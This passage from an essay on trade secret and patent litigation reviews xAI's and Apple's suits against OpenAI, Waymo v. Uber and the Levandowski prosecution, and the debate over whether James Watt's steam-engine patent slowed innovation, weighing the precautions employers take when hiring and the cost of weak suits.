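xAI then amended its complaint, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the amended version in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. She gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint again. It asked instead for a six-month pause to investigate, which she refused in March. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had called the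 request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

xAI's next complaint concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had worked on the later stages of training Grok 4. While still employed by xAI, Li gave OpenAI a presentation as part of a job application. xAI argued that OpenAI had induced him to reveal secrets by asking for a talk on the technical aspects of a past project, in an area where OpenAI was behind. It also argued that OpenAI had acquired the secrets by listening.

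Lin rejected both arguments in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 15 June 2026). She wrote that asking candidates about previous work is routine in hiring and does not by itself suggest that the employer wants anything secret. If it did, employers could be liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. xAI had not explained why Li couldn't discuss his field without revealing secrets, and the complaint did not show that OpenAI had asked for xAI's proprietary methods.

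xAI also said the interviewers should have realised what they were hearing, because the first of Li's slides bore the words "confidential material". Lin found too many gaps in this argument. Li might have used the slides only as notes. The interviewers could have taken the label to mean that the job application was confidential, since Li had a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI. Even if they understood that it referred to xAI's information, companies mark plenty of documents confidential that aren't trade secrets. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a biotech company allegedly received a report that had Genentech's name and "Internal Only" on the cover, along with a warning not to show it to anyone.

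Her last reason could help employers most. She held that even if OpenAI had known it was hearing secrets, it would not have "acquired" them under the federal Act merely by receiving them, because acquisition requires active conduct. An employer would therefore not become liable just because a candidate said too much, though it could if it then used the information. That reasoning may also reward employers for not looking too closely at what candidates tell them.

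Lin made the dismissal final in her court because xAI had already had several chances to state a claim. xAI proposed gathering evidence from other litigation, but she expected it to have investigated before suing. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI had given notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Lin's last reason may be the most open to challenge, because the Ninth Circuit has used a broad dictionary definition of "acquire" when interpreting Idaho's trade secret law.

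The ruling doesn't clear Li, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a claim. In a separate suit against Li, xAI won a temporary restraining order after the court found that xAI was likely to succeed, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. Li invoked the right against self-incrimination when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. An employer can therefore win its case while the engineer it wanted to hire still faces legal trouble.

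### Cases with evidence of copying

In *Mattson v. Applied Materials* (2023), Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, had the kind of evidence that xAI lacked. One of its engineers emailed himself documents marked confidential before leaving for Mattson, a competitor. He then made false statements in two exit interviews and deleted emails after the lawsuit began. In all, seventeen departing employees wiped their company phones. A California appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against both the engineer and Mattson.

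A new employer can also lose at trial. IPWatchdog also describes *Applied Medical v. Jarrells* (2024), in which an employee put files in a folder named "Good Stuff", copied them to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. The jury found him and the new employer liable.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is closer to these cases than to xAI's, though the facts are still in dispute. Apple sued in July 2026, after OpenAI had begun developing consumer devices and hired more than 400 former Apple employees. *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, kept a company laptop when he left for OpenAI and used a security flaw to download dozens of confidential files. Apple also accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple vice president, of using Apple's internal codenames to question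 job candidates about unreleased products. Tan allegedly told candidates to bring batteries, circuit boards and other parts to "show and tell" sessions, and gave recruits an internal document about Apple's security procedures for people who resign.

These allegations go well beyond asking a candidate to describe a past project. If Apple can prove them, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it received information passively. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information.

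OpenAI denies wanting or using Apple's secrets. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) reproduces messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help finding information after he left Apple. In one exchange, about a week after Liu's last day, a former colleague was still signed in to Liu's iCloud account and copying files that Apple needed. OpenAI blames Apple for failing to cut off departing employees' access, which it says leaves some of them with files they don't want or know about. The messages show that file access isn't always sorted out when an employee leaves, but they don't explain all the downloads that Apple alleges.

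Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI in October to hand over some evidence early. The order covered the guides and scripts it used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group, and complete copies of the data on devices it had already collected. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that he refused, for now, to make OpenAI hand over every document on its research into metal finishes, power management and batteries. He acknowledged that complying with even the narrower requests would be "onerous", and called OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous".

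At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's proprietary information. He was less willing to allow an inspection of every device and repository that contained Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied, as Levytam reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, according to Sellers's *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (2026).

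OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining confidential product information through an employee who spent about six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Apple's practices on personal devices and accounts let Apple "accuse virtually any departing employee". Apple denies using the returning employee to get OpenAI's secrets, and Business Quarter's *OpenAI countersues Apple over trade secrets* (2026) quotes it as calling the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own suit.

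### What cautious employers do

Employers can take precautions before a recruit arrives and during her first months. They rarely publish what these precautions cost, so the costs in the last column below are rough judgements.

| Precaution | What the employer does | Cost in research time |
|---|---|---|
| Interview rules | Tells candidates and interviewers to avoid confidential details | Very little, but the employer learns less about the candidate |
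| Written certification | Asks the recruit to sign that she has kept no files and will use no secrets | Less than an hour |
| Forensic check | Pays a specialist to search her devices and accounts for the old employer's files | Days, or weeks if the search finds something |
| Restricted duties | Keeps her off projects that resemble her old work | Months of her most useful expertise |
| Clean room | Has people with no knowledge of the rival's technology design the product | Often months, because the team can't ask her for help |
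| Indemnity | Promises to pay her legal costs and any damages | None directly |

A new hire's certification that they took no files is easy to get but weak, since a person who took files may also lie about it. A forensic check is more reliable, but the new employer shouldn't do it itself. If its own staff open a rival's documents during the search, they expose the company to the material it was trying to keep out.

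Clean rooms are best known from software. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell software compatible with IBM's personal computer without copying IBM's code. One group studied the original and wrote a description of what it did, and programmers who had never seen the code wrote a new version from the description. The method guards against a trade secret claim only if the description leaves out the secrets. It also produces a dated record of how the team reached its design, which is useful evidence of independent derivation, but independent derivation is no defence to a patent claim.

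An indemnity makes a nervous recruit more willing to move, but it adds to L, the new employer's loss if it is defeated in court. If the indemnity covers claims from a particular former employer, as Uber's did for Anthony Levandowski, that former employer can argue that the new one expected such claims.

The most expensive precautions are the ones that keep people from lawful work. If our startup pays the laser engineer $400,000 a year, keeps her off lasers for six months, and finds her half as useful on other projects, it loses about $100,000 worth of her work even if nobody sues. Checking her laptop for stolen files helps deter theft, but keeping her from lawful work is a chilling effect, though a much smaller one than not hiring her.

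### Safeguards against weak suits

California requires a plaintiff to identify its trade secrets with reasonable particularity before beginning discovery on a claim under the state's trade secret law. Otherwise, a company could sue a former employee on suspicion, read the new employer's files, and then decide what to accuse the employee of stealing. The rule also gives the defendant an early chance to show that the supposed secret was already public.

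In *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), a dispute between biotech companies, the Ninth Circuit held that this rule does not apply to claims under the federal Act. A trial judge had thrown out most of Quintara's alleged secrets at the discovery stage because Quintara had not described them precisely enough. The appeals court reversed, explaining that whether a description is precise enough should usually be decided at summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) or at trial. A plaintiff can therefore avoid California's rule by bringing only a federal trade secret claim.

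The Ninth Circuit's approach has reasonable arguments behind it. A company may not know what a former employee took until it sees the evidence, and too much detail in a public complaint would destroy the secret. According to Cult of Mac, Apple relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling to make the second argument when OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Judges still have some control over discovery. Apple sued under the federal Act and for breach of contract, but it had given OpenAI a preliminary list of secrets by October, and Davila took that into account when he ordered early discovery. He also postponed Apple's requests for "Apple Originated Information" until Apple defined the term more narrowly.

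Under California's trade secret law, a court can also award a defendant its legal fees if the claim was objectively specious and the plaintiff brought or maintained it in bad faith. In *FLIR v. Parrish* (2009), a thermal camera maker had sued former officers who were planning a competing business. By the time of the trial, the business had no funding, employees, product or customers. FLIR's chief executive testified that "we can't tolerate a direct competitive threat". FLIR had to pay about $1.64 million in fees.

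In *SASCO v. Rosendin* (2012), an electrical contractor lost a bid to a competitor and sued over former employees who had joined that competitor. SASCO assumed the employees must have taken its secrets, and the court upheld a fee award of $484,943 against it. IPWatchdog reports that in a review of more than 50 unpublished decisions, plaintiffs who sued on suspicion likewise had to pay the defendants' legal fees. But a sample of fee decisions leaves out defendants who settled because they couldn't afford to fight, so it can't show how often a wrongly accused company recovers its legal fees.

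OpenAI has asked for about $1 million in fees from xAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). The figure suggests how much a large company can spend on a case that ends before ordinary discovery.

The earlier example shows roughly how much these safeguards could help. If the startup is certain to win but has a 30% chance of facing a suit that costs $4 million to defend, its expected cost is $1.2 million. About half of the $4 million goes to lawyers. The probabilities in the alternatives below are invented, but the $1 million cost of an early dismissal is based on OpenAI's request.

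| Safeguard | Expected cost of litigation |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million |
| A 10% chance of recovering the $2 million in legal fees | $1.14 million |
| Half of suits end early, at a cost of $1 million each | $750,000 |
| Fear of a fee award cuts the chance of a suit from 30% to 20% | $800,000 |

Fee awards do little for a defendant who rarely receives one, but they could matter a good deal if they discourage weak suits. Early dismissal helps even if the plaintiff still sues. None of these changes brings the cost close to zero, so the startup would still drop a lawful project worth $500,000. Fee awards also don't make up for the engineers' lost time or replace an investor who backed out during the case.

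The safeguards probably matter less to a company like OpenAI, which hired hundreds of people from Apple and several from xAI despite the risk of a suit. OpenAI needed nine months to defeat xAI's claims in the trial court. A startup with less than a year's cash might have turned the same engineers away, and without a lawsuit there would be no court record of that decision.

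## What happened in Waymo v. Uber?

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber in February 2017 over technology that Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer, had allegedly brought to Uber. The companies settled a year later, during the trial. Levandowski had copied thousands of files, so the case is a poor example of a suit against an innocent rival. But Waymo also made claims that had little to do with those files, and those claims matter more to whether lawsuits chill lawful research.

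### From Google to Otto

Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, which started in 2009 and became Waymo in December 2016. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (2017) gives the most detailed account of his departure. In it, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Waymo's request for a preliminary injunction. Alsup thought Waymo would probably prove the facts in that account at trial, mostly without contradiction.

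In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Waymo's lidar. On 11 December he installed special software on his work laptop and downloaded over 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from a password-protected server. About a fifth of the data came from lidar folders. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop. In January 2016 he told the same colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company. He founded that company, Ottomotto (usually called Otto), on 15 January and resigned from Google without notice on 27 January.

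Uber was involved before Levandowski resigned. In mid-January its executives drew up a list of milestones for his new company, Otto, and by 29 January Uber was discussing how to vet Otto for a purchase "in anticipation of litigation". By March it had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine Levandowski's files and devices. On 11 April Uber and Levandowski agreed to defend themselves jointly against any lawsuit, and Uber signed the indemnity mentioned earlier. In August it bought Otto for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving programme.

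Uber therefore took some of the steps that cautious employers take, but not the most burdensome one. It could find no document showing that it had kept Levandowski away from its lidar designs. It also did not produce an offer letter in which Levandowski promised to bring nothing with him, although it had such a letter from Sameer Kshirsagar, a Waymo manager who followed him to Otto.

Several other Waymo employees followed Levandowski, which made Waymo suspicious. Around October 2016, a Google forensics engineer discovered the downloads. Google began an arbitration against Levandowski that month, but Waymo didn't sue Uber until it had evidence that Uber was using its designs. On 13 December, a circuit board supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email about Uber's lidar. The attached drawings showed a board that closely resembled Waymo's. In February, Waymo also obtained a document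 in which Otto had told Nevada that it had a custom-built lidar. Uber later argued that Waymo had waited too long to sue, but Alsup thought it reasonable to wait for evidence of use.

### What Waymo claimed

Waymo's *Complaint* (2017), filed on 23 February, accused Uber and Otto of misappropriating trade secrets under federal and California law, infringing patents and competing unfairly. Waymo said that it had spent tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of engineering hours on its lidar, and that Uber and Otto had built a comparable system in only nine months.

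The drawings from the supplier were evidence for both main claims. For the trade secret claim, Waymo also had to link Uber's design to Levandowski's files or to something else its former employees had taken.

Waymo eventually listed 121 trade secrets. The complaint also claimed the lessons from "dead-end" designs that had proved too complex or expensive.

### What the injunction forbade

Alsup issued the preliminary injunction on 11 May 2017. He found that Waymo had raised "serious questions" and was likely to suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that the order was in the public interest and would protect Waymo much more than it would burden Uber. These findings were enough for an injunction, so he did not have to decide that Waymo would probably win.

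Judge Alsup found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and evidence that Uber knew or should have known about it. The evidence that Uber had used the files was weaker. Searches of Uber's servers had found none of them, though the companies disputed how thorough the searches were. But Uber's current lidar, called Fuji, matched Waymo's on two details of its circuit boards, including the exact positioning of the laser diodes. An Uber engineer testified that the number used for the positioning "was easy to type", which Alsup did not find credible.

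Levandowski invoked his right against self-incrimination and answered almost no questions. Uber said it had developed Fuji independently, but its account did not mention any work by him. Alsup found it hard to believe that Levandowski had contributed nothing, because Uber had hired him to lead the programme as part of a $680 million deal.

The order required Uber to:

- remove Levandowski from all lidar work, and do everything it could to prevent him from discussing lidar with its employees, suppliers or customers;
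- use its full authority to stop anyone from using the downloaded files and to have them returned by 31 May;
- report under oath, by 23 June, everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files;
- hand over a log of every communication in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to anyone at Uber or its suppliers;
- let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect all its ongoing lidar work, and let a court-appointed supervisor visit its facilities to check that it was complying.

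Uber remained free to develop Fuji and its self-driving cars. Alsup refused to stop it from using even the two matching details, because the evidence so far did not justify the hardship this would cause. Levandowski could keep his job as long as he stayed away from lidar, which Uber had told him to do shortly before the order. A jury verdict for Waymo could still have led to a permanent ban on using Waymo's secrets.

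Waymo's own conduct was one reason the order was so narrow. The first trade secret on its list covered a general way of arranging lasers behind a lens, which Alsup dismissed as "Optics 101". He wrote that a company could own its particular solution to an engineering problem but not every solution of the same general kind. Waymo had also kept changing its description of its secrets as Uber responded. Alsup wrote that barring Uber from using all 121 claimed secrets would effectively have halted Uber's self-driving work until the trial.

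The order was limited, but Stanford Law School quotes one of its professors, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, as saying she was surprised that Alsup had granted an injunction at all. She also called his decision to refer the case to federal prosecutors highly unusual.

Alsup had pointed out that Uber could threaten to fire Levandowski to get the files back. Uber fired him later in May, saying he had failed to cooperate with an investigation related to the suit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo Drops Three Of Its Four Claims In Suit Against Uber*.

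### How the patent claims fell away

The complaint named three patents and Waymo soon added a fourth. None of them reached the jury.

| Patent | What it covered | When Waymo dropped the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 922 | One lens that both sends and receives the laser beams | July 2017 |
| 464 | Another version of the shared lens | July 2017 |
| 273 | A small lens that straightens each laser's beam | July 2017 |
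| 936 | A circuit that charges and fires the lasers | September 2017 |

Waymo had based its injunction request on the two shared-lens patents. Its expert had never seen Uber's lidar and inferred the design from the supplier's drawings and the Nevada document. When Waymo's side inspected Fuji, they found no shared lens. Alsup wrote that the expert was "flat-out wrong" and called the patent accusations in the request meritless.

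Waymo then argued that Spider, an older Otto design, infringed the patents. Uber had abandoned Spider in October 2016, four months before the lawsuit, without producing a working prototype. Alsup asked both sides to narrow the case for trial, as Fortune (2017) reported, and on 7 July Waymo dropped the three claims that concerned Spider. In a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo Drops Most Patent Claims in Autonomous Tech Fight With Uber*, Uber called this another sign that Waymo had "overpromised and can't deliver".

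The 936 patent was a more serious threat because Waymo was asserting it against Fuji. In August 2017, Uber agreed to redesign Fuji to avoid it. By then, an engineer with no connection to either company had asked the patent office to re-examine the patent.

Eric Swildens had faced a similar lawsuit in 2002, when the internet company Akamai sued his startup, Speedera, over patents and trade secrets. Three years later, after paying lawyers up to $1,000 an hour, Swildens sold Speedera to Akamai at a discount, for $130 million. When he read about Waymo's suit, he thought the circuit in the 936 patent looked too simple to be new. He soon found a similar one in an earlier patent by David Hall, the founder of the lidar maker Velodyne. Waymo's patent cited Hall's on its front page, but the original examiner had thought that Hall's circuit lacked an inductor, a component that stores energy in a magnetic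 field, even though Hall's patent mentioned inductors several times.

Swildens filed a 101-page request for re-examination on 1 August and paid the $6,000 fee himself. Waymo dropped its 936 claim on 13 September, two days before the patent office ordered the re-examination. Waymo said it had received assurances that Uber would not infringe, while Uber said the patent claims had been "a complete misfire". Swildens thought his request had played a part. The timing suggests he may be right, but Uber's redesign had also left Waymo with less to gain from a trial on the patent.

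A year later, examiners rejected 53 of the patent's 56 claims, including all 20 that the office had originally granted, according to IPWatchdog's *Waymo Patent Asserted Against Uber Suffers Setback in Reexamination* (2018). The examiners found that Hall had already disclosed everything in 34 of the claims. Waymo had added the other three during the re-examination, and they depended on an unusual way of connecting one component. Waymo could still appeal.

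In an Ars Technica article reproduced in Slashdot's *Vigilante Engineer Stops Waymo From Patenting Key Lidar Technology*, Swildens argued that Waymo's infringement claim was spurious and that Uber had therefore redesigned its Fuji lidar unnecessarily. If he was right, the redesign is the clearest example in the case of a company giving up a lawful design because of a lawsuit. The change was small, since Uber altered a circuit and didn't abandon lidar. Uber told Ars Technica that it wouldn't change the design back.

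Uber could have requested the re-examination itself. A professionally prepared request costs about $50,000, far less than a patent trial, but the process usually takes around two years, and the trial was then due in October 2017. A redesign removed the risk sooner, but it left the patent in place for Waymo to use against other lidar developers. Those developers benefited from Swildens's work without paying for it.

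### The trial and the settlement

The trade secret claims shrank too. At Alsup's insistence, Waymo cut its list from 121 secrets to nine, and he threw out one of those before trial. In September 2017, an appeals court ordered Uber to hand over the report that Stroz Friedberg had written for it before the purchase, according to Courthouse News. According to the report, Levandowski said he had found five disks of Google data at home, told Uber executives about them in March 2016 and later had them shredded. He also said Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, wanted nothing to do with the disks. Levandowski's account suggests that Uber knew he had Google's data, but that Kalanick didn't ask for it.

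Alsup postponed the trial twice, the second time in November, after prosecutors told him about a letter in which a former Uber security employee accused the company of using disappearing messages to hide evidence. The trial began on 5 February 2018. Jurors heard four days of testimony, including Kalanick's, and the companies announced a settlement on 9 February.

Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million at a $72 billion valuation. Waymo had sought up to $2.6 billion over a single secret, according to a headline collected by Susman Godfrey (2025), the law firm that defended Uber at trial. Uber also promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software, and the companies agreed to hire an independent expert to check the software. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, said he did not believe any of Waymo's secrets had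 reached Uber.

Opinions differed about who had won. *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018) reported that industry observers saw the deal as a success for Khosrowshahi. Gizmodo later said that neither side had clearly won and called the payment "a relative pittance". But $245 million was more than a third of what Uber had paid for Otto.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the eight remaining items were trade secrets, whether Uber had used them, or what they were worth. Alsup considered it entirely possible that Levandowski had kept the files on his own devices and consulted them at home, but no court decided whether that would have made Uber liable. Alsup's injunction rested on provisional findings from a few weeks of evidence.

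### What happened to Levandowski

Google's arbitration against Levandowski was over the recruiting of its staff for a rival business. The arbitrators completed their award in December 2019, and he owed Google about $179 million. He filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 and tried to make Uber pay under the indemnity it had given him. Uber (2020) replied in a court filing that he had obtained the indemnity by repeatedly assuring it that he was bringing no confidential information from Google. All three eventually settled, but the dispute shows that a recruit can't be sure an indemnity will protect them when they need it.

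In August 2019, a grand jury indicted him on 33 counts of stealing or attempting to steal trade secrets, according to *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. He pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the rest.

The document in that count was a weekly progress report on Google's project, not a lidar design. Levandowski admitted that it was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it to benefit himself and Uber, and that the loss from his theft could be as much as $1.5 million. He also admitted downloading thousands of other files. His plea confirms much of what Waymo had said about him, but it doesn't show that Uber's engineers used the files.

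On 4 August 2020, Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution to Waymo. *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, quotes the judge as calling the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Prosecutors had asked for 27 months and Levandowski for home confinement, according to Transport Topics' *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*. Alsup let him stay out of prison until the risk from Covid-19 had receded. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the sentence, but the pardon did not cancel what he owed Google.

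### The effects on Uber's programme

Some of the lawsuit's effects on Uber are well documented. Uber lost the head of its self-driving programme, redesigned part of Fuji and gave up $245 million in equity. It also had to let a competitor's lawyers and expert inspect its lidar work. Its legal costs must have been large, but Uber didn't publish them. Uber abandoned Spider before Waymo sued, so that wasn't an effect of the lawsuit.

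In November 2019, Uber told investors that the independent expert checking its self-driving software had made final "adverse findings" about certain functions. Uber said in the filing, quoted in Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*, that it would probably have to pay a licence fee or change the design. It said changes could take substantial time and "limit or delay" its production of self-driving technology. Waymo told Engadget (2019) that the findings further confirmed its allegations.

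These findings are the best evidence that some of Waymo's technology did reach Uber. They are a little surprising, because the trial was about lidar hardware. Uber didn't say which functions were involved, or whether they came from copied files or former Waymo engineers' memories.

It is much harder to say how much the lawsuit slowed Uber down. In its 2019 filing, Uber warned investors about a possible delay but did not report one. Engineers and managers must have spent time on searches, interviews and testimony, but there is no public estimate of how much. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, by which time it had other serious problems.

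Even a reliable estimate of the delay would not show how much lawful research the lawsuit held up. If Uber had saved six months by using Waymo's secrets and then lost six months replacing them, the lawsuit would have cancelled an unfair advantage without chilling lawful research. Time spent redesigning a circuit because of an invalid patent is a delay to lawful work, because Waymo had no right to stop Uber from using the original.

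### A response to theft or a warning to rivals?

Waymo said in *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017) that it welcomed competition, but not "through unlawful actions". The evidence about Levandowski supports that account of the suit. Even Uber's CEO, Khosrowshahi, said in 2019 that "it sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information from Google (Newcomer and Chang, 2019, *Uber CEO Says It ‘Sure Looked Like’ Levandowski Took Google’s Files*).

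The injunction also treated Levandowski differently from the colleagues who had followed him. Kshirsagar had exported five Waymo documents before leaving, but he swore he had done so for his job at Waymo and had kept no copies. Alsup did not bar him from working on lidar. Alsup thought safeguards against "brazen misappropriation" would hardly discourage legitimate competition.

A company that hires from a market leader could still reasonably see the case as a warning. Kristie Prinz, a Silicon Valley lawyer quoted in IPWatchdog's *Waymo v. Uber* (2017), described how these disputes usually start. The old employer writes to the new one, accusing it of misappropriation and often demanding that it fire the recruit. According to the article, this dispute was unusual because it went beyond the letter. It gave startups that later received such letters an example of what might follow.

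The breadth of Waymo's claims would have worried that startup most. Uber had to respond to four patents and 121 alleged secrets, but by trial none of the patents and only eight of the secrets were still in the case. Waymo had strong evidence against one engineer, but it also used the lawsuit to claim general principles of optics and a circuit that patent examiners later decided it hadn't invented. Uber could pay for the months of litigation it took to remove those claims, but a startup might have run out of money first.

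However, an ordinary employer can avoid much of what made Uber vulnerable by taking the usual hiring precautions and not planning to buy a recruit's company while the recruit still works for a rival. Because Waymo and Uber settled, no court decided whether those steps would have protected Uber.

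## Did patent wars hold back earlier technologies?

Self-driving cars are still changing quickly, so it is hard to know how they would have developed if Waymo had never sued Uber. Earlier technologies are easier to judge because historians can see what happened after the lawsuits ended. Critics of the patent system often cite the steam engine, the car and the aeroplane, and, more recently, the smartphone. If lawsuits held these technologies back, new companies should have been scarce while the threat of being sued lasted, and progress should have sped up once it ended.

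### Steam engines

Eighteenth-century mines used Newcomen engines to pump out floodwater. These engines wasted a lot of coal because, at every stroke, they heated a cylinder with steam and then cooled it to condense the steam. James Watt avoided this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He patented the separate condenser in 1769, and in 1775 he and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, persuaded Parliament to extend the patent until 1800.

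Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives a duty of about 9.5 million for an improved Newcomen engine of 1772 and 26 million for Watt's mature design. This efficiency made Watt's engine especially attractive in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to bring in coal by sea from Wales. Boulton and Watt charged the mines a third of what they saved on coal.

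The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine (2008), in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, suggest that Watt's use of the law may have set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. They point out that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt's patent was in force, and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years afterwards. Fuel efficiency changed little during the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Jonathan Hornblower had designed a promising engine with more than one cylinder, but it needed a separate condenser, so Boulton and Watt could take him to court. According to Boldrin and Levine, other inventors, including Richard Trevithick, held back their own improvements until the patent expired.

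Watt's patent had a chilling effect only if it kept inventors away from engines it didn't cover. Blocking improvements that needed his condenser doesn't count, because nobody could lawfully use the condenser without a licence before 1800.

The main technology that Watt's patent may have held back is the high-pressure engine, which did not need a condenser and became the basis of most later progress. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that it developed only after 1800, but they blame other factors, including a widespread belief that high-pressure steam was too dangerous. They think the patent may even have hastened the engine's development by giving Trevithick a reason to invent around it. Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, had already accused Boldrin and Levine of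 distorting the historical record in a lecture. Boldrin and Levine thanked them in the book for their corrections, but Selgin and Turner, in *Watt, Again?*, found many of the same faults in the book's account.

Whether Watt's patent held back other steam engines depends largely on how broad it was. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, reports Selgin and Turner's argument that English law did not allow anyone to patent a general idea, so Watt owned only the condenser. Nuvolari reads the patent as covering any engine that used steam as its "working substance". On that reading, even an inventor who avoided the condenser had reason to fear a suit.

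Historians also disagree about how aggressively Boulton and Watt enforced their patent. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used new archival evidence to argue that they were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. Haber and Lamoreaux (2021), in *The Battle Over Patents*, summarise his account of Hornblower, who patented his engine in 1781 and marketed it to the same mines for nearly two decades. Boulton and Watt did not take legal action against him until 1799, partly because they doubted that their patent would survive in court and partly because many of Hornblower's customers were paying them royalties anyway.

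This is strong evidence against the story that Boulton and Watt crushed Hornblower, but a threat can deter people without a lawsuit. By 1795, they had been in court against another engine builder, Bull. Nuvolari writes that they also frustrated several Cornish engineers by refusing them licences. Some mine owners ignored the patent and hired local engineers to build "pirate" engines.

In the 1799 case, all four judges sided with Watt. One of them, Lord Kenyon, did so despite believing that patents could cause "great oppression" to "inferior mechanics", according to Bottomley (2016), in *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*. Modern critics worry about much the same people, small competitors who can't afford a lawsuit.

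The best test is Cornwall, where steam engines got worse after Watt's patent expired in 1800. If the patent had been the main obstacle, they should have improved soon afterwards. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) records a "great deterioration" immediately after Boulton and Watt left the county. The mine owners were enjoying the end of the royalties and neglected their engines.

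Progress resumed about a decade later. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on the design and performance of each engine. The next year, Trevithick built a high-pressure engine with a condenser, and he let anyone copy it. Engineers still had no good theory of how steam engines worked, so comparing many designs helped them decide what to try next. Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, put the average duty at 28 million before the improvements that began in 1821 and above 50 million by the time he was writing. The duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to more than 100 million.

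Boldrin and Levine's fivefold improvement therefore started ten years after the patent expired, and the reports seem to explain it better than the patent's expiry does. The rest of Britain was slower still. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* found that Watt's low-pressure engine remained the favourite outside Cornwall until at least the late 1840s. This made economic sense at first, because the early high-pressure engines without a condenser were cheap and compact but burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. The horsepower figures are also weak evidence, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and faster later, with or without a patent.

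Even so, Nuvolari thinks that Watt's patent did serious harm to innovation, and Cornish engineers seem to have agreed. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% in the period up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers were leading the field. Cornish mines had also learned to wait for patents to expire. When Arthur Woolf offered them his patented engine in 1812, on terms like Boulton and Watt's, most waited until his patent expired in 1818. This is good evidence that the patent delayed the use of Woolf's engine, but not that it discouraged research.

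Watt's patent is unlikely to have delayed the whole industrial revolution by decades. Langlois cites a calculation by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine. This doesn't measure the value of the improvements that Watt may have blocked, but steam was still too small a part of the economy for them to have made that much difference.

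Watt himself is the clearest example of an inventor who had to change a design because of a patent. The best way to turn a piston's up-and-down motion into rotation was a crank with a flywheel, but James Pickard had patented that combination, so Watt used a less efficient set of gears until Pickard's patent expired in 1794.

### Cars

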